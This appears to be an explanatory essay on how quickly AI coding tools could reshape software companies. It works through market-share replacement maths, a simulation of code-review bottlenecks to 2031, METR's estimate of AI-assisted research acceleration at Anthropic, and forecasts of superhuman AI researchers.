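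How long replacement takes depends on how fast the new companies gain on the old ones. Suppose companies with redesigned workflows hold 2% of a market and the rest hold 98%. The ratio between the two shares is 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The redesigned companies hold half of the market when the ratio reaches 1, so it has to grow by a factor of 49. If it grows by a factor *g* every year, this takes

years = ln 49 / ln *g*

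If sales at the other companies stay constant, a *g* of 1.5 means that the redesigned companies grow by 50% a year. The table also shows how long they need to reach 90%, and what happens if they start with 10% of the market.

| Yearly growth of the ratio | From 2% to half | From 2% to 90% | From 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 21 years | 33 years | 12 years |
| 1.5 times | 10 years | 15 years | 5 years |
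| 2 times | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years |

The same process can take years or decades, depending on a growth rate that nobody has measured. A startup can easily double its sales while it is small, but a whole group of companies will find it much harder to keep doubling its share relative to the rest. Customers are slow to leave a program that holds ten years of their invoices, and faster development may not win them over. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* suggests that a company that develops software ten times as fast can still lose if it reacts hastily to weak signals from the market.

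The change could happen faster than the table implies, because old companies can copy the new workflows or buy the startups. Each one that does so adds to the redesigned share.

Replacement of old firms by new ones works less well for changing how banks, hospitals and manufacturers write software for their own use. A startup with a better workflow cannot take over a bank's internal systems unless the bank buys them from outside. If the bank keeps writing its own, competition can force a change only by threatening the bank's whole business, of which software is just one part.

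### Two paths to 2031

According to Woodruff, the November version of Chen and Stratton's study ends with a simulation of how the speed of review would affect software output over the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

These totals amount to growth of about 10% a year on the slow path and 35% a year on the fast one. In 2031, output on the fast path would be 2.8 times as high as on the slow one. The slow path's rise of 57.8% in five years would still be a large gain for almost any industry, and it requires no improvement in code review. But after 2031, better coding agents would add almost nothing on that path, and companies could stay at that level until they changed how they check code.

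The simulation does not show which path companies will follow. Chen and Stratton built its model around coding and review, so it also cannot show whether customers would want 4.4 times as much software, or whether deciding what to build would become the next bottleneck. Too little demand or a bottleneck in deciding what to build would make the fast path slower than the simulation suggests.

Woodruff worries that managers will respond to the higher figure by making review look faster. They could let more changes through automatically, have one model approve another's work, or set targets for approval times. The resulting faults might not appear until months later.

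### If AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement, the exception Narayanan allows for, has become easier to imagine since METR studied AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees over 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

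The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

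The finding offers evidence for both sides of the dispute about software companies. It suggests that an organisation doing craft knowledge work can speed up a great deal within about a year, which counts against the premise that reorganisation cannot go much faster now. Yet Anthropic's engineers contribute over 45 times as much code as in 2024, while its models improve only about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, and doubling the pace of discovery may take far more than twice the work, but the extra code has not led to proportionally faster progress. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects its overall progress to lag behind measures such as code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

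METR's estimate changed some forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly an AI system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, all of the group's forecasters expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

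Kokotajlo discussed the question later that month with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of the podcast that accompanies Patel (2026). The table gives their forecasts and others.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
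| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. If they could, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it a high probability. This argument is also about a bottleneck, because chips and data could limit AI research as reviewers can limit work in a software company.

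Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they leave out the time companies need to put it to use. Forecasts of full automation come closest to including that time. But full automation presumably covers far more than software, so someone can accept Erdil's median of 2040 and still expect most software companies to change well before then. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may still think banks will need another ten years to reorganise. That AI might help build agents that can fill every role at the invoicing company, but the owners would still have to decide how much to let the agents do unsupervised.

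Economists and AI insiders have disagreed for years about AI's economic effects, and new evidence has not brought them much closer. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Suppose an economist gives rapid change a 5% chance, an engineer gives it 60%, and both read a finding that is three times as likely if change will be rapid as if it will be slow. If they update correctly, the economist moves to about 14% and the engineer to about 82%, which widens the gap between them from 55 to about 68 percentage points.
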